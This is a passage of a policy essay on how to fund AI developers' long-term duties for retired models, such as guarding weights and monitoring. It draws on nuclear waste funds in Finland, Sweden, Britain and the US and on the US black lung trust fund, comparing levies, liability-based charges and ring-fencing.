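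The British arrangement also gave the operator little reason to economise. The fund reimbursed EDF Energy for all qualifying work, and the government had limited powers to reject a plan as poor value. Since 2021 the company has been able to gain or lose up to £100 million, depending mainly on how well it removes the fuel. Hunterston B became the first station to finish removing its fuel in April 2025, on time and within budget. One station is weak evidence about the others, but it suggests that near-term estimates for a well-defined job can be accurate, even in an industry whose long-range forecasts have been poor.

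### What the AI duties might cost

No AI developer appears to have published figures for what it spends on guarding old weights, keeping retired models usable or monitoring them, though Anthropic calls its promise to preserve weights low-cost. Simple arithmetic with hypothetical prices can at least show which items would account for most of the cost.

Storing a model's weights would cost very little. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. If a terabyte costs €25 a month, three copies cost €1,800 a year, or €54,000 over thirty years. Even at ten times this price, storage would remain a minor item.

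Running the model costs more, and the amount depends on how often anyone needs it. If it requires sixteen specialised chips at €3 an hour each, keeping it available all year would cost about €420,000, while 200 hours of testing would cost €9,600. These prices assume that suitable chips and software still exist. After ten years, somebody might have to maintain obsolete machines, or adapt the model to new ones and check that it still behaved the same way. Nuclear operators have a similar problem, because the people who know a reactor's layout may retire before dismantling begins.

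Staff would be the largest expense. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one security post around the clock takes at least four full-time people, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. At €150,000 each, five people would cost €750,000 a year and €22.5 million over thirty years, more than 400 times the cost of storage. Three such posts, thirty monitoring analysts at €200,000 each and one model running continuously would cost about €8.7 million a year, excluding offices, audits and legal advice.

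Most of these costs barely depend on the number of models. A guarded facility costs nearly the same whether it holds one set of weights or fifty, and analysts can watch several related models at once. This makes a single developer's liability hard to define. A large company that already employs a security team could honestly report that guarding one more old model costs it almost nothing. If the company failed, whoever took over its models would have to pay for a new team.

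The estimate should use the price that an outsider would charge to do the work from scratch. Finland's act similarly counts the cost of maintaining an organisation as well as the cost of the tasks. In Canada, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a nuclear company may not reduce its estimate by the value of equipment it hopes to salvage. An AI developer should not be able to subtract the resale value of its chips either, because their price could collapse in the same downturn that ruined the company.

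The best way to replace invented prices would be to ask firms for offers. Finnish estimates of nuclear dismantling costs already draw on offers from equipment suppliers and dismantling companies. A regulator could ask secure data centres and testing firms what they would charge to keep a particular model offline for ten years, or to run a monitoring service for five. The risk is that bidders would learn how much money the fund held and set their bids accordingly. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that nuclear contractors may set their prices to use up the money available, especially when the job is unusual and few others can do it. Guarding and testing advanced AI models is also work that few firms can do.

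### An invented example

Suppose a developer's duties will cost €10 million a year for thirty years, followed by a final €20 million to test, archive and securely delete its models. These figures are invented and in today's prices. Without discounting, the assessed liability is 30 × €10 million + €20 million, or €320 million.

If the fund expects to earn a return of r a year after inflation, and pays each bill at the end of the year, the sum it needs today in millions of euros is:

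10 × [1 − (1 + r)^−30] / r + 20 / (1 + r)^30

The first part is the value today of the thirty yearly payments, and the second is the value of the final payment. At 2 percent the total is about €235 million, and at 4 percent it is €179 million. The same calculation for shorter duties gives very different results:

| Length of the yearly work | No discounting | 2% real return | 4% real return |
|---|---|---|---|
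| 3 years | €50 million | €48 million | €46 million |
| 10 years | €120 million | €106 million | €95 million |
| 30 years | €320 million | €235 million | €179 million |

The estimated cost depends far more on how long the work lasts than on the discount rate. Requiring a developer to monitor its models for thirty years instead of three adds €270 million to the undiscounted cost, and the choice of period belongs to legislators. If the duties last only three years, discounting changes the estimate by less than €5 million, so a regulator could sensibly use the undiscounted figure.

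Optimism about returns is dangerous when a duty lasts thirty years. A fund that collected €179 million based on an assumed annual return of 4 percent, but earned only 2 percent, would run out of money in the twenty-third year, with nothing left for the remaining monitoring or the final deletion.

Costs can also rise faster than inflation. If they rose 4 percent a year faster, a fund that earned 4 percent after inflation would need the full €320 million at the start, because its returns would only cover the increase. Finland does not discount future costs, which has the same effect as assuming that they will grow as fast as the fund. The British estimate did grow by roughly 4 percent a year above inflation for sixteen years.

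The drawback of the Finnish method is that it would take €141 million more from the developer at the outset than discounting at 4 percent would. The developer might otherwise spend that money on research, including safety research. If returns were good and costs stayed flat, much of it would turn out to be unnecessary. The Finnish method is still the better default for long-term obligations, because the fund can return a surplus, whereas the developer may no longer exist to cover a shortfall.

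### Which duties anyone can cost today

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers ordinary forecasting methods much more suitable for dismantling reactors than for waste disposal, because dismantling ends with a clean site and relies on existing technology. The cost of waste disposal depends on political choices that may change several times before the work is finished.

Several of an AI developer's duties resemble dismantling a reactor, in that their cost can be estimated. Keeping a file of technical records for ten years is easy to cost. So is storing weights offline until a fixed date and then deleting them, once someone has decided how secure the storage must be. A few extra months of service for customers who depend on a model should also be possible to cost, because the developer knows what it costs to run the model and how many people use it.

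The cost of monitoring is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many incidents an old model will cause or how long people will use it. A regulator could still budget for a defined service, such as six analysts who follow reports about a model for five years. The cost of that team would be fairly certain, but six analysts might not be enough, and an exact price could give a false impression that the problem was under control. Nobody can recall open weights, so the cost of monitoring them is finite only if the term is fixed. This method does not work for accident compensation.

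Finland's method begins with an approved plan, and AI developers have neither approved plans for their old models nor any record of carrying them out. A sceptic might therefore call the method premature for AI, but Finland also began early. It adopted its funding rules in 1987, and Posiva, the companies' joint disposal firm, received permission to build the repository only in 2015. Until parliament changed the law in 1994, the national strategy included sending nuclear waste abroad. The companies were paying for a plan that later changed, and regular reviews allowed the estimates to change with it.

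Finland's example is good evidence against the claim that estimates must wait for experience, but weaker evidence that early estimates are accurate, because most of the Finnish work still lies ahead and the final bill is unknown. Finland also had advantages that an AI fund would lack. Its officials could count the spent fuel, and its reactors would earn money for decades, which left plenty of time to correct an early mistake.

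An AI model may be on sale for only a year. With reviews every three years, a developer could release and withdraw a model before anyone checked the first estimate. Finland's rule for newcomers, which requires a new estimate every year, would suit AI better. A developer could submit its first plan and estimate before release, with a generous margin for uncertainty, and update both when it withdrew the model. By then it would know how many customers still depended on the model, what incidents had occurred and whether the weights were still worth guarding.

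## Per-unit levies and charges set by the remaining liability

Once a regulator has estimated what a developer's duties will cost, it must choose how to collect the money. A per-unit levy is a charge on each unit sold or produced, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a million tokens. A liability-based charge is a yearly payment that brings the company's share of the fund up to a target based on its estimated remaining costs. Both methods can raise the same total if sales go as expected, but the choice between them matters if sales fall short.

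### How Finland sets the yearly charge

Under the act that Eduskunta passed in 2026, a nuclear company's charge for the year is the result of a subtraction:

charge = fund target − fund holding

For an established plant, the fund target equals the company's assessed liability for the previous year. The fund holding is what the company already has in the fund, including its share of the past year's investment gains or losses. If the target is €500 million and the company holds €480 million, it must pay €20 million by the end of March. If it holds €530 million, the fund must return the surplus by the first working day of April, minus any money needed for a small buffer against investment losses.

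Electricity sales do not appear in the formula, so an idle year lowers the charge only by leaving less new waste to deal with.

The formula also rewards a company for doing its waste work. When the company finishes a job estimated at €30 million, its liability and its next target both fall by that amount. In principle, a company that did the job for €25 million would keep the other €5 million, an incentive the British fund long lacked.

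New plants get more time because their target starts as a fraction of the liability. It must rise to the full liability well before the plant is due to close, and the new act allows up to 40 years for this, compared with 25 under the old one. If the fraction rose evenly, a plant with a liability of €1 billion would have a target of €400 million after ten years under the old limit, but only €250 million under the new one. In the meantime, the state relies on the company's securities for the rest.

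A forty-year build-up period may be reasonable for a reactor, since Loviisa could end up running for 73 years. AI models often stay on sale for about a year, so their build-up period would have to be months. Owners of Finnish repositories may also wait until the last ten years of operation to set aside money for the state's monitoring after closure. Copying that concession would be risky, because nobody can say in advance when an AI developer's last years have begun.

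### How Sweden charges per kilowatt-hour

Swedish reactor owners pay a fee for each kilowatt-hour they deliver. The average fee in 2025 was SEK 0.08, according to *Funding*, a page by SKB, the company that manages the industry's waste. At that rate, the owner of a reactor that delivers 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year pays SEK 640 million. If a long repair halved the reactor's output, the owner would pay SEK 320 million, although dismantling the reactor would cost as much as before.

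The fee depends on an estimate of future costs, unlike an ordinary sales tax. Every three years SKB sends a cost report to the National Debt Office, which reviews the figures and proposes the fees and guarantees. The government makes the final decision on fees every year, according to the Nuclear Waste Fund. If reactors deliver less electricity than expected, or costs rise, the government can increase the fee per kilowatt-hour.

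A company that no longer delivers nuclear energy can't pay by the kilowatt-hour, so the government sets its fee as a sum in kronor. Without this rule, an owner could end its payments by closing its reactors, just as the expensive work began.

In its September 2025 report, SKB estimated that the remaining work would cost SEK 151 billion from 2027, including allowances for risk. The fund held about SEK 83 billion at the end of 2024. Future fees and investment returns must supply the difference, and the owners have given guarantees worth SEK 81 billion to cover unpaid fees and unforeseen events.

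Sweden's levy and Finland's liability-based charge both start from an estimate of remaining costs, and they differ mainly in when the money is collected. Sweden relies on future electricity sales for part of it, while Finland expects an established company to have the full amount in the fund already. Relying on future sales is fairly safe for a reactor with decades of predictable output ahead of it, but much less safe for an AI product that a competitor can make obsolete in a few months.

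### What happens when a model sells badly

Suppose the invented developer, whose duties will cost €320 million without discounting, expects to sell 800 trillion tokens before it withdraws its models. A levy would have to be €0.40 per million tokens to cover that cost. If the developer sells only half as many tokens, the levy will raise €160 million, leaving a shortfall of €160 million.

Under a liability-based charge, the developer would still owe the missing €160 million. The table assumes that the developer expected to sell 200 trillion tokens in each of four half-years and that its fund target rises in four equal steps. It excludes investment returns.

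| Half-year | Tokens sold | Levy of €0.40 per million | Liability-based charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 trillion | €80 million | €80 million |
| 2 | 120 trillion | €48 million | €80 million |
| 3 | 60 trillion | €24 million | €80 million |
| 4 | 20 trillion | €8 million | €80 million |
| Total | 400 trillion | €160 million | €320 million |

A regulator could try to make up the shortfall by raising the rate, as Sweden can. After the second half-year the fund would hold €128 million. If the regulator correctly predicted that the developer would sell only 80 trillion more tokens, it would have to charge €2.40 per million tokens, six times the original rate. If it waited another half-year, it would have to charge €8.40. Customers would probably leave long before the rate got that high, which would reduce sales further. Once the developer withdraws the model, the levy can't raise any more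 money, whatever the rate.

The levy can also collect too much. If the developer sold 1,600 trillion tokens, it would pay €640 million for duties that might cost little more than before, because most of the money goes on guards and analysts, and sales barely affect how many are needed. A levy therefore needs a refund rule, which Finland's formula already includes.

The liability-based charge has its own serious weakness because it doesn't shrink when the developer's income does. Suppose the developer earns €1 billion in the first half-year and €100 million in the fourth. An €80 million charge would take 8 percent of its revenue in the first and 80 percent in the fourth. The charge is meant to protect the public if the developer goes bankrupt, but it could help cause the bankruptcy, and an insolvent developer would leave part of the charge unpaid.

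Collecting the money earlier would help, because the fund would already hold the full €320 million by the time sales collapsed. If the developer had to reach that target within two half-years, it would pay €160 million in each, which is 16 percent of its revenue in the first and about 27 percent in the second. That is a heavy burden on a new product, but it falls when the developer is most able to pay.

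### A levy on coal that fell short

The United States has used a per-unit levy to fund a long-term obligation since the late 1970s. Coal dust scars miners' lungs, and many disabled miners claim benefits late in life. Of the miners who received federal benefits in 2024, 93 percent were 62 or older, according to *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The mining company that last employed a disabled miner normally has to pay the benefits. If that company no longer exists or does not pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead.

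Congress financed the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund mainly through a tax on each ton of coal sold in the United States, because it wanted the coal industry to bear the cost instead of taxpayers (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo 2023, *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*). The tax is $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and $0.55 for coal from surface mines, capped at 4.4 percent of the price. Apart from temporary reductions, these dollar amounts have not changed since 1986.

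The black lung fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2024). In 2008 the government forgave $6.4 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced the other $6.5 billion, which the fund was supposed to repay from its yearly surpluses. Domestic coal production then declined, and tax receipts fell with it.

The US Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that in the 2024 financial year the fund's receipts covered all its benefits and administrative costs, and 31 percent of its interest and bond repayments. A year later they covered 10 percent of its interest and bond repayments. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects that receipts will cover only 44 percent of benefits and none of the interest in 2027. The fund will owe about $291 million in interest that year,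 two and a half times what it will pay in benefits. It will need $4.24 billion in new advances from the Treasury, most of it to repay earlier advances.

Meanwhile, the number of people in the benefits programme has fallen from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025, although the most severe form of the disease is becoming more common. A levy that raises too little in its early years can therefore leave a debt that grows larger than the original obligation.

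The fund had been borrowing for almost thirty years before sales began to decline in 2008, so its history doesn't isolate the effect of falling sales. Its rate was too low from the start, and Congress never tied it to a regular estimate of what miners would be owed. Recalculating the rate, as Sweden does with its fee, would have helped with that problem, but it would have helped less with the shrinking market because a higher tax per ton would have made coal harder to sell.

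Bankruptcies made the shortfall worse. The Department of Labor lets a coal company insure itself against its miners' claims if it provides security, but for years the department set the amount without estimating the company's future liability. When several self-insured companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, the fund took on about $865 million in expected benefits. According to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026), the department had relied on a company's size as evidence that it could pay in future. An AI developer's very high valuation may be similarly weak evidence that it can meet its long-term obligations.

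Weak demand for coal reduced the fund's tax receipts and also bankrupted companies whose miners then turned to the fund. A levy on tokens would have the same flaw, because a collapse in demand for AI would reduce the AI fund's income just as failing developers left it their models to look after.

The government's attempted remedy is already in doubt. In 2024 the US Department of Labor issued a rule requiring self-insured coal companies to provide security for 100 percent of their liability, down from the 120 percent it had first proposed. In July 2026 it proposed to repeal that requirement. The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Scott Slams Trump Administration Failing to Hold Coal Operators Accountable* (2026) estimates that coal companies have shifted about $1 billion in liabilities to taxpayers in recent years. This is an opponent's estimate, but it is not far above the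 figure the department gave for the earlier bankruptcies alone.

Miners have still received their benefits because the Treasury has kept lending, but the arrangement has failed to keep the cost away from taxpayers. An AI fund financed by a levy could easily end up the same way if legislators were willing to lend to it.

### Choosing a unit for AI

A levy on AI also needs a unit, such as tokens, the computing power used in training, revenue, or the number of models.

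| Unit | Can a regulator measure it? | Link to the duty | Easiest way to avoid it | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Developers count them, but not in a standard way | Follows use, then stops at withdrawal | Run the model abroad or put more text in each token | Small bills, but a large share of the price of cheap models |
| Training compute | Roughly, from the chips and running time | Follows capability, not use | Start from somebody else's model | None below a threshold |
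| Revenue | Yes, unless AI is part of a larger product | Weak | Bundle AI with other products or give it away | In proportion to sales |
| Fee per model | Yes, once the law defines a model | Good for archives, poor for shared costs | Keep updating one model under the same name | Heavy |

Tokens seem the closest equivalent to kilowatt-hours, and developers already count them for billing. But unlike kilowatt-hours, tokens are not a standard unit, because each developer decides how its models divide text into them. One model may need 1,000 tokens for a page and another 1,300, so a flat per-token levy would be 30 percent higher for the second model on the same page. A developer could lower its levy by redesigning its tokens, without changing what the model does or how much monitoring it needs. The law would also have to specify how to treat images and sound, the tokens a model generates while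 working towards an answer, and a developer's own internal use.

A flat levy on tokens would raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. A levy of €0.40 per million tokens would add 4 percent to the price of a model that costs €10 per million. It would triple the price of a small model that costs €0.20 per million, though the small model is probably less dangerous. The regulator could set different rates for different models, but it would then need to estimate each model's likely cost to the fund, which is most of the work of setting a liability-based charge.

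The amount of computing used in training is more closely linked to a model's capability. More capable models are also more attractive to thieves, so their weights cost more to guard. EU law already uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models it presumes to carry systemic risk. The amount is fixed before the model goes on sale, so a later fall in sales can't reduce what the developer owes. However, training compute doesn't indicate how many people will use a model, or for how long. It also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as developers learn to match existing models with less computing, or build new models on top of existing ones with little extra computing.

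Revenue is the easiest unit for a company that sells only AI, because its auditors already check the figure. If a company adds AI to a search engine or an office program, somebody must decide how much of the price is for the AI. A levy on profit would raise nothing at present from some of the most important developers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey of possible taxes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no US federal corporate income tax. But revenue is a poor measure of duties, because a free model with dangerous skills might need a great deal of monitoring after withdrawal and a profitable translation service almost none.

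A per-model fee would suit tasks that each model needs separately, such as keeping a technical file for ten years. It would suit guarding weights less well, because that cost barely rises with the number of models. A €1 million fee would be trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but could stop a company with €5 million in revenue from releasing a second model. Developers would also argue about what counts as one model, since they often release several sizes and dated versions under a single name.

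None of these units tracks a developer's full obligations. The regulator would do better to base each developer's total on an estimate of its remaining costs, and use a unit only to divide expenses that developers share. For example, if one facility guarded the old models of six companies, the regulator could divide the facility's cost partly by the number of models and partly by training compute. It could use a company's revenue to set how quickly the company had to pay, but not how much it owed.

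A regulator could assess each company individually because only about 5 to 15 fall under the safety chapter of the EU's code. A per-unit levy is attractive when thousands of firms must pay and nobody can examine them all. If the number of AI developers covered grew into the hundreds, smaller ones could pay a standard fee, as long as their models were not especially dangerous and their duties would not last long.

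### Open weights have no meter

A developer can count the tokens that a model produces on its own servers, but not those that other people produce with the model's published weights. The number of downloads is a poor substitute, because one company might download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while thousands of hobbyists might download it and never use it.

The law could require cloud companies to count the tokens that open models produce on their servers. That would cover many commercial users, but not those who own their computers or use servers in another country. It would also make somebody other than the developer pay, which would weaken the developer's incentive to consider later costs before publishing a model.

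A token levy could make the fund's task harder. It would raise the price of closed models, which a developer can still switch off, and leave many users of open models untaxed. Open models are only a few months behind, so some customers would have a cheaper substitute. The levy would then lose revenue, and more use would move to open models, which nobody can recall.

A regulator could set a liability-based charge without metering usage. It could estimate the cost of a fixed task, such as five years of monitoring public forums and malware for misuse of a particular model, and charge the developer that amount when it publishes the weights. If the monitoring cost €1.2 million a year, the charge would be €6 million without discounting.

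That amount would be minor for a large company, but it could stop a university from publishing a model that other researchers need. Exempting models below a certain level of capability would protect most academic work. An exemption above that level is harder to justify, because a dangerous model costs just as much to monitor when its purpose is charitable. A government that wanted such a model published could pay the charge itself, which would put the cost in its budget from the start.

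### Proposals to tax AI and what the money is for

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans by some progressive American politicians to spread the wealth of the AI boom, ranging from taxes on tokens to an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. It names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry.

A bill from late summer 2026 would put an excise tax on AI tokens. The money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

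Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund to pay for worker training and for energy and water infrastructure. *AI for America*, from his office, leaves open how companies would pay into it. The options include charges based on large-scale use of power, water and land, on profits from advertising tools that use AI, and on windfall revenue from AI, with a focus on the biggest frontier companies. The fund would not depend on Congress's yearly spending decisions, and its governance should protect it from short-term political and business pressure. In those respects it resembles a nuclear waste fund more than an ordinary tax.

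Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more radical bill in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The shares might make the public richer if the companies thrived, but they would be a bad reserve for a developer's obligations after it failed, because its shares would have lost most of their value.

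None of these plans sets money aside for monitoring old models or guarding their weights. Their purposes are much broader, which affects what unit it makes sense to tax. If companies replace workers with AI, they will probably use more tokens, so a token tax could be a reasonable way to pay for new jobs because it would raise more money as the need for them grew. But it could be a poor way to pay for decommissioning, since a reserve for retired models needs its money after token sales have ended.

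Token use is only loosely linked even to job losses. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a poem may use as many tokens as a firm that uses one to answer letters in place of an employee. Critics can also object that the tax discourages useful work along with harmful work, and that developers would pass much of it on to customers. A national tax would put domestic developers at a disadvantage unless it also applied to tokens customers buy from abroad.

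Developers that are losing money could add that a new tax would make them more likely to fail. Ramzanali partly answers this by pointing out that the tax system already favours the industry. Data centres are often exempt from sales tax and pay less property tax, and companies can deduct the cost of equipment quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. This is a good argument for asking those five profitable companies to pay more. It is a weaker reply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither is among the five, though both benefit indirectly from cheaper data centres.

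Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes without recommending any, and cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in the most contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Public support makes some kind of AI tax more likely, but it could also make a reserve harder to create. If a token tax already paid for child care, legislators would have to either cut that spending or add a second charge for a purpose few voters have heard of. A charge that covers only a company's own estimated costs, with any excess refunded, would at least be easier to distinguish from a general tax.

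### What makes a company pay

Finland's system depends largely on the fact that a nuclear company cannot legally run a reactor without a licence and cannot move the reactor to another country to avoid the charge. Under Finnish law, the licence holder must pay, and it must hand over its first securities within a month of its operating licence taking effect. By then, the company has spent billions on a plant that is worthless unless it can run.

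If the company then provides too little security, the economy ministry must order it to pay the missing amount into the fund, no later than a month after the security was due. If the company misses a payment and ignores a deadline to correct this, the ministry may cash in the securities it holds, so the state can collect at least part of the money even if the company refuses to cooperate.

Most AI developers have neither a licence nor a fixed site. The EU, Californian and New York laws on advanced models impose duties on developers but don't require a licence to release a model. Developers often rent computers from other companies in several countries. A ten-gigabit connection can carry a two-terabyte model abroad in under half an hour. The developer's staff and customers are harder to move, but a government cannot rely on the model staying in the country.

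A large market has some power over foreign developers because they want its customers. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that offer their models there, and the European Commission can already order a recall. The EU could pass a law that made a funded plan a condition of offering a powerful model on its market. A developer could avoid the charge by staying out, but it would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers. This would work less well for small countries, whose markets a developer could more easily give up, and hardly at all for open weights, which would reach Europe anyway.

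Finland's new act has a rule for foreign nuclear waste that suits this situation better than its rules for power plants. Anyone who wants to bring in foreign waste for treatment or short-term storage normally needs a permit. The applicant must also provide security, based on the estimated cost of dealing with the waste in Finland plus 25 percent, in case the waste never leaves. The security must be in place before the waste enters the country and stay valid for three months after it leaves. A regulator could similarly ask a foreign AI developer for money or security before release, while the developer still wants something from the regulator.

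Governments could also collect from businesses with fixed sites. Ramzanali's list includes taxes on data centres, cloud computing and imported or exported AI chips. Data centres are large, depend on the local electricity grid and are hard to move, so their owners are much easier to charge than developers. But a data centre may run thousands of programs unrelated to advanced AI, and its owner does not know which models will need monitoring in ten years. Cloud companies would be more useful as collectors. The law could forbid them to run a powerful model for the public unless its developer had paid, just as a bank may refuse to release a mortgage loan until the buyer has insured the house.

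Requiring a licence to develop the most powerful models would bring AI closest to the nuclear system. A regulator could demand a plan and a first payment before training began, and refuse the next licence to a company that had not paid for its old models. But licensing would also give the regulator great power over a young industry, and established developers might welcome it if it kept out competitors. A fund alone would not justify such a regime, because a narrower condition on release could secure most of the money. If a government introduced licensing for safety reasons, however, it should include the cost of retirement in the conditions.

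Any means of enforcement has to work while the developer is still in business. A government can't put pressure on a developer that has stopped selling AI by refusing to let it release its next model. In the example, the €160 million that the developer still owes would be one more claim on any assets it has left.

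## Separating the money from the company and the state budget

Ring-fencing means legally separating the money set aside for an AI developer's long-term obligations, so that neither the developer's creditors nor the government can use it for other purposes. Without ring-fencing, a developer can pay every charge on time and still leave nothing for those obligations. If the developer goes bankrupt, its lenders, suppliers and employees will claim whatever it owns. If a government holds the money, ministers facing a deficit may spend it on something else, or refuse to release it because that would increase the reported deficit.

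### Four ways to hold a reserve

The weakest arrangement is a provision, an entry in the company's accounts that records a future duty as a liability. Fortum's balance-sheet figure for Loviisa is an example. A provision lowers the company's reported profit and shows investors the cost, but it doesn't set any cash aside. The company can spend its money on other things, and if it fails, its creditors will share whatever is left.

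A segregated account at least contains money, which the company promises to use only for a set purpose, such as guarding old models. Auditors can check the balance every year. But the account still belongs to the company, so creditors can normally claim it if the company goes bankrupt. The company can pledge the account to the state, which would then have first claim on it, but the state might still have to wait for a court's permission to use the money, and the guards could go unpaid in the meantime.

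With a private trust, the company gives the money to a trustee, usually a bank, which becomes the legal owner and must spend it for the stated purpose. American nuclear companies keep their money for dismantling reactors in such trusts. The company's creditors can claim only what the company could have claimed, which is any money left when the work is finished. However, American bankruptcy courts can reverse some payments from the last 90 days before a filing, and some older ones if an insolvent company got too little in return. If a developer filled its trust only in the weeks before bankruptcy, the money might therefore go back to its creditors.

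A state fund outside the budget also takes the money away from the company, but it puts it closer to the politicians.

| Form | Protection from the developer's creditors | Protection from a government short of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Provision in the books | None | Not needed, as there is no separate money to take |
| Segregated account | Weak, unless the company pledges it | Fairly strong, as it is private property |
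| Private trust | Strong, except for late payments | Fairly strong, as the trustee can sue |
| State fund outside the budget | Strong, if the company can withdraw only a surplus | Depends on rules that legislators can change |

### How Finland divides and governs its fund

Finland chose a state fund. Each company "basically has its own 'account'" in it, according to *Nuclear Waste Management Fund* (Väätäinen, 2018), an economy ministry presentation. TVO's account then made up 55 percent of the fund, and VTT's 0.3 percent. Posiva also needed a separate holding when it was preparing to join. The fund created one in 2025 by moving money out of Fortum's and TVO's holdings, according to the Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's review of the accounts.

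No company pays for another's waste. If VTT's holding did not cover the cost of dealing with the remains of its research reactor, VTT would have to make up the difference, and Fortum would owe nothing. But the companies share investment results. Under the act Eduskunta passed in 2026, the fund divides each year's profit or loss among the holdings in proportion to their size. The fund lends money to the companies themselves, and loans it cannot recover count as losses. If one company held €600 million and another €400 million, an unrecovered loan of €10 million would cost the first €6 million and the second €4 million, whichever of them had borrowed it.

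The act's chapters on the fund contain no special rule for bankruptcy, but they protect the money by letting a company withdraw only its surplus. If the government orders a company to hand its waste over to the state, the fund sets aside the corresponding part of the company's holding. The state may spend that part only on the waste, and the company gets back any surplus. A liquidator who took the company's place should be able to claim only that surplus. An AI fund would be safer with an explicit clause to that effect, because creditors with hundreds of millions at stake would test any ambiguity.

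The Finnish state can borrow from the fund but can't lawfully treat its money as income. At least a fifth of the main reserve is available to the state, either through government bonds or as a fixed-term transfer to the treasury. If it takes a transfer, each year's budget must include the money to repay what falls due and to compensate the fund for lost interest. The state did not use its right to borrow in 2025, although the fund held about a quarter of its assets in Finnish government bonds.

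The government appoints the fund's board for three years at a time. The board has a chair, a vice-chair and up to five other members, and the economy and finance ministries each propose one member. The board decides how to invest the money. Nuclear companies have no reserved seats on the board, but they can have up to three on a committee that advises it. The managing director and staff are economy ministry officials.

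The same ministry appoints the fund's two auditors, after asking the companies to propose one of them. If the auditors find a serious problem during the year, they must immediately tell the board, the ministry and the companies. The auditors had no criticisms of the 2025 accounts. Finland's national audit office does not audit the fund.

The economy ministry confirms how much each company owes, supervises and staffs the fund, approves its accounts and can dismiss its board members. The companies are a useful check on how the fund invests because they get any surplus back, but they have no reason to complain if the ministry sets their targets too low. A ministry that wanted to attract AI companies would also have reason to set low targets, so an AI fund should have an auditor who reports to parliament and also examines the cost estimates.

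### The American fund that cannot spend its money

The much larger US fund for nuclear waste shows why a law must do more than state what money is for. Under a 1982 law, reactor owners would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and in return the government would take their spent fuel and dispose of it, starting on 31 January 1998. A reactor that delivered 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay $8 million. The fees went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, a separate account at the US Treasury.

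Congress can spend the fund only on nuclear waste and must approve the spending each year, but the budget rules give it a reason not to. Bearden (2015), testifying for the Congressional Research Service, explained that the fees count as negative spending in the year the government collects them, and that the accumulated balance does not reduce the deficit in later years. If companies pay $750 million this year, this year's deficit falls by that amount, but releasing the money twenty years later raises that year's deficit by the same amount.

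The Department of Energy had testified earlier that it could not receive even the fund's yearly income for its intended purpose without a significant recorded effect on the deficit. Money for the waste programme also counted towards the caps on ordinary government spending, so the programme had to compete with unrelated programmes for money that its own users had paid.

The government never opened a repository. The law allowed it to consider only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the Obama administration decided to abandon. Electricity companies and state regulators sued, arguing that they should not have to pay for a plan that no longer existed. The appeals court in Washington agreed in November 2013.

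In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (Silberman, 2013), the main issue was the department's duty to check every year whether the fee was too high or too low. The department concluded that it couldn't tell, because it estimated that the fund would end up somewhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus. Silberman called a range that large "absolutely useless". The government objected that dropping the fee might shift the cost to future customers. Silberman accepted that it could, but replied that any adjustment of the fee has some such effect.

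The court ordered the department to propose a fee of zero until it could make a proper assessment or Congress passed a new plan. The department sent the proposal to Congress in January 2014. The fee would fall to zero unless Congress acted within 90 days, according to Power Magazine. Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* reports that collection of about $750 million a year stopped that May.

The fund has kept growing without it. It held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. It earned $1.9 billion that year, almost all from investments, and spent $22 million. Since 1983 the programme has spent $11.5 billion, two-thirds of it on Yucca Mountain and other work on a first repository. The remaining tasks include managing the fund's investments and providing security at the Yucca Mountain site,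 according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

Meanwhile, the spent fuel has stayed at the reactors, and the companies have successfully sued the government for the cost of storing it. The government had paid them $565 million by 2009, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony (Cawley 2009). The total has since passed $10.6 billion, according to the C3 Newsmag opinion piece *America’s Nuclear Renaissance Deserves a Fuel Policy to Match*. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) reports that in 2024 the department expected to owe a further $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion.

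The damages come from a general Treasury account for legal judgments, not from the waste fund. Taxpayers therefore pay for the delay, even though electricity customers have already paid for disposal that has not happened.

The fund's money has not gone missing, and Congress did not legally redirect it to roads or defence, but it could not be put to use. Hezir (2011), a paper on the fund's place in the budget, describes two remedies. Congress could designate the fund as a trust fund, or turn it into a revolving fund that could pay for approved work without a new vote each year. A revolving fund would help more, because "trust fund" is largely a label in the US federal budget. Neither change would have settled where to put the waste.

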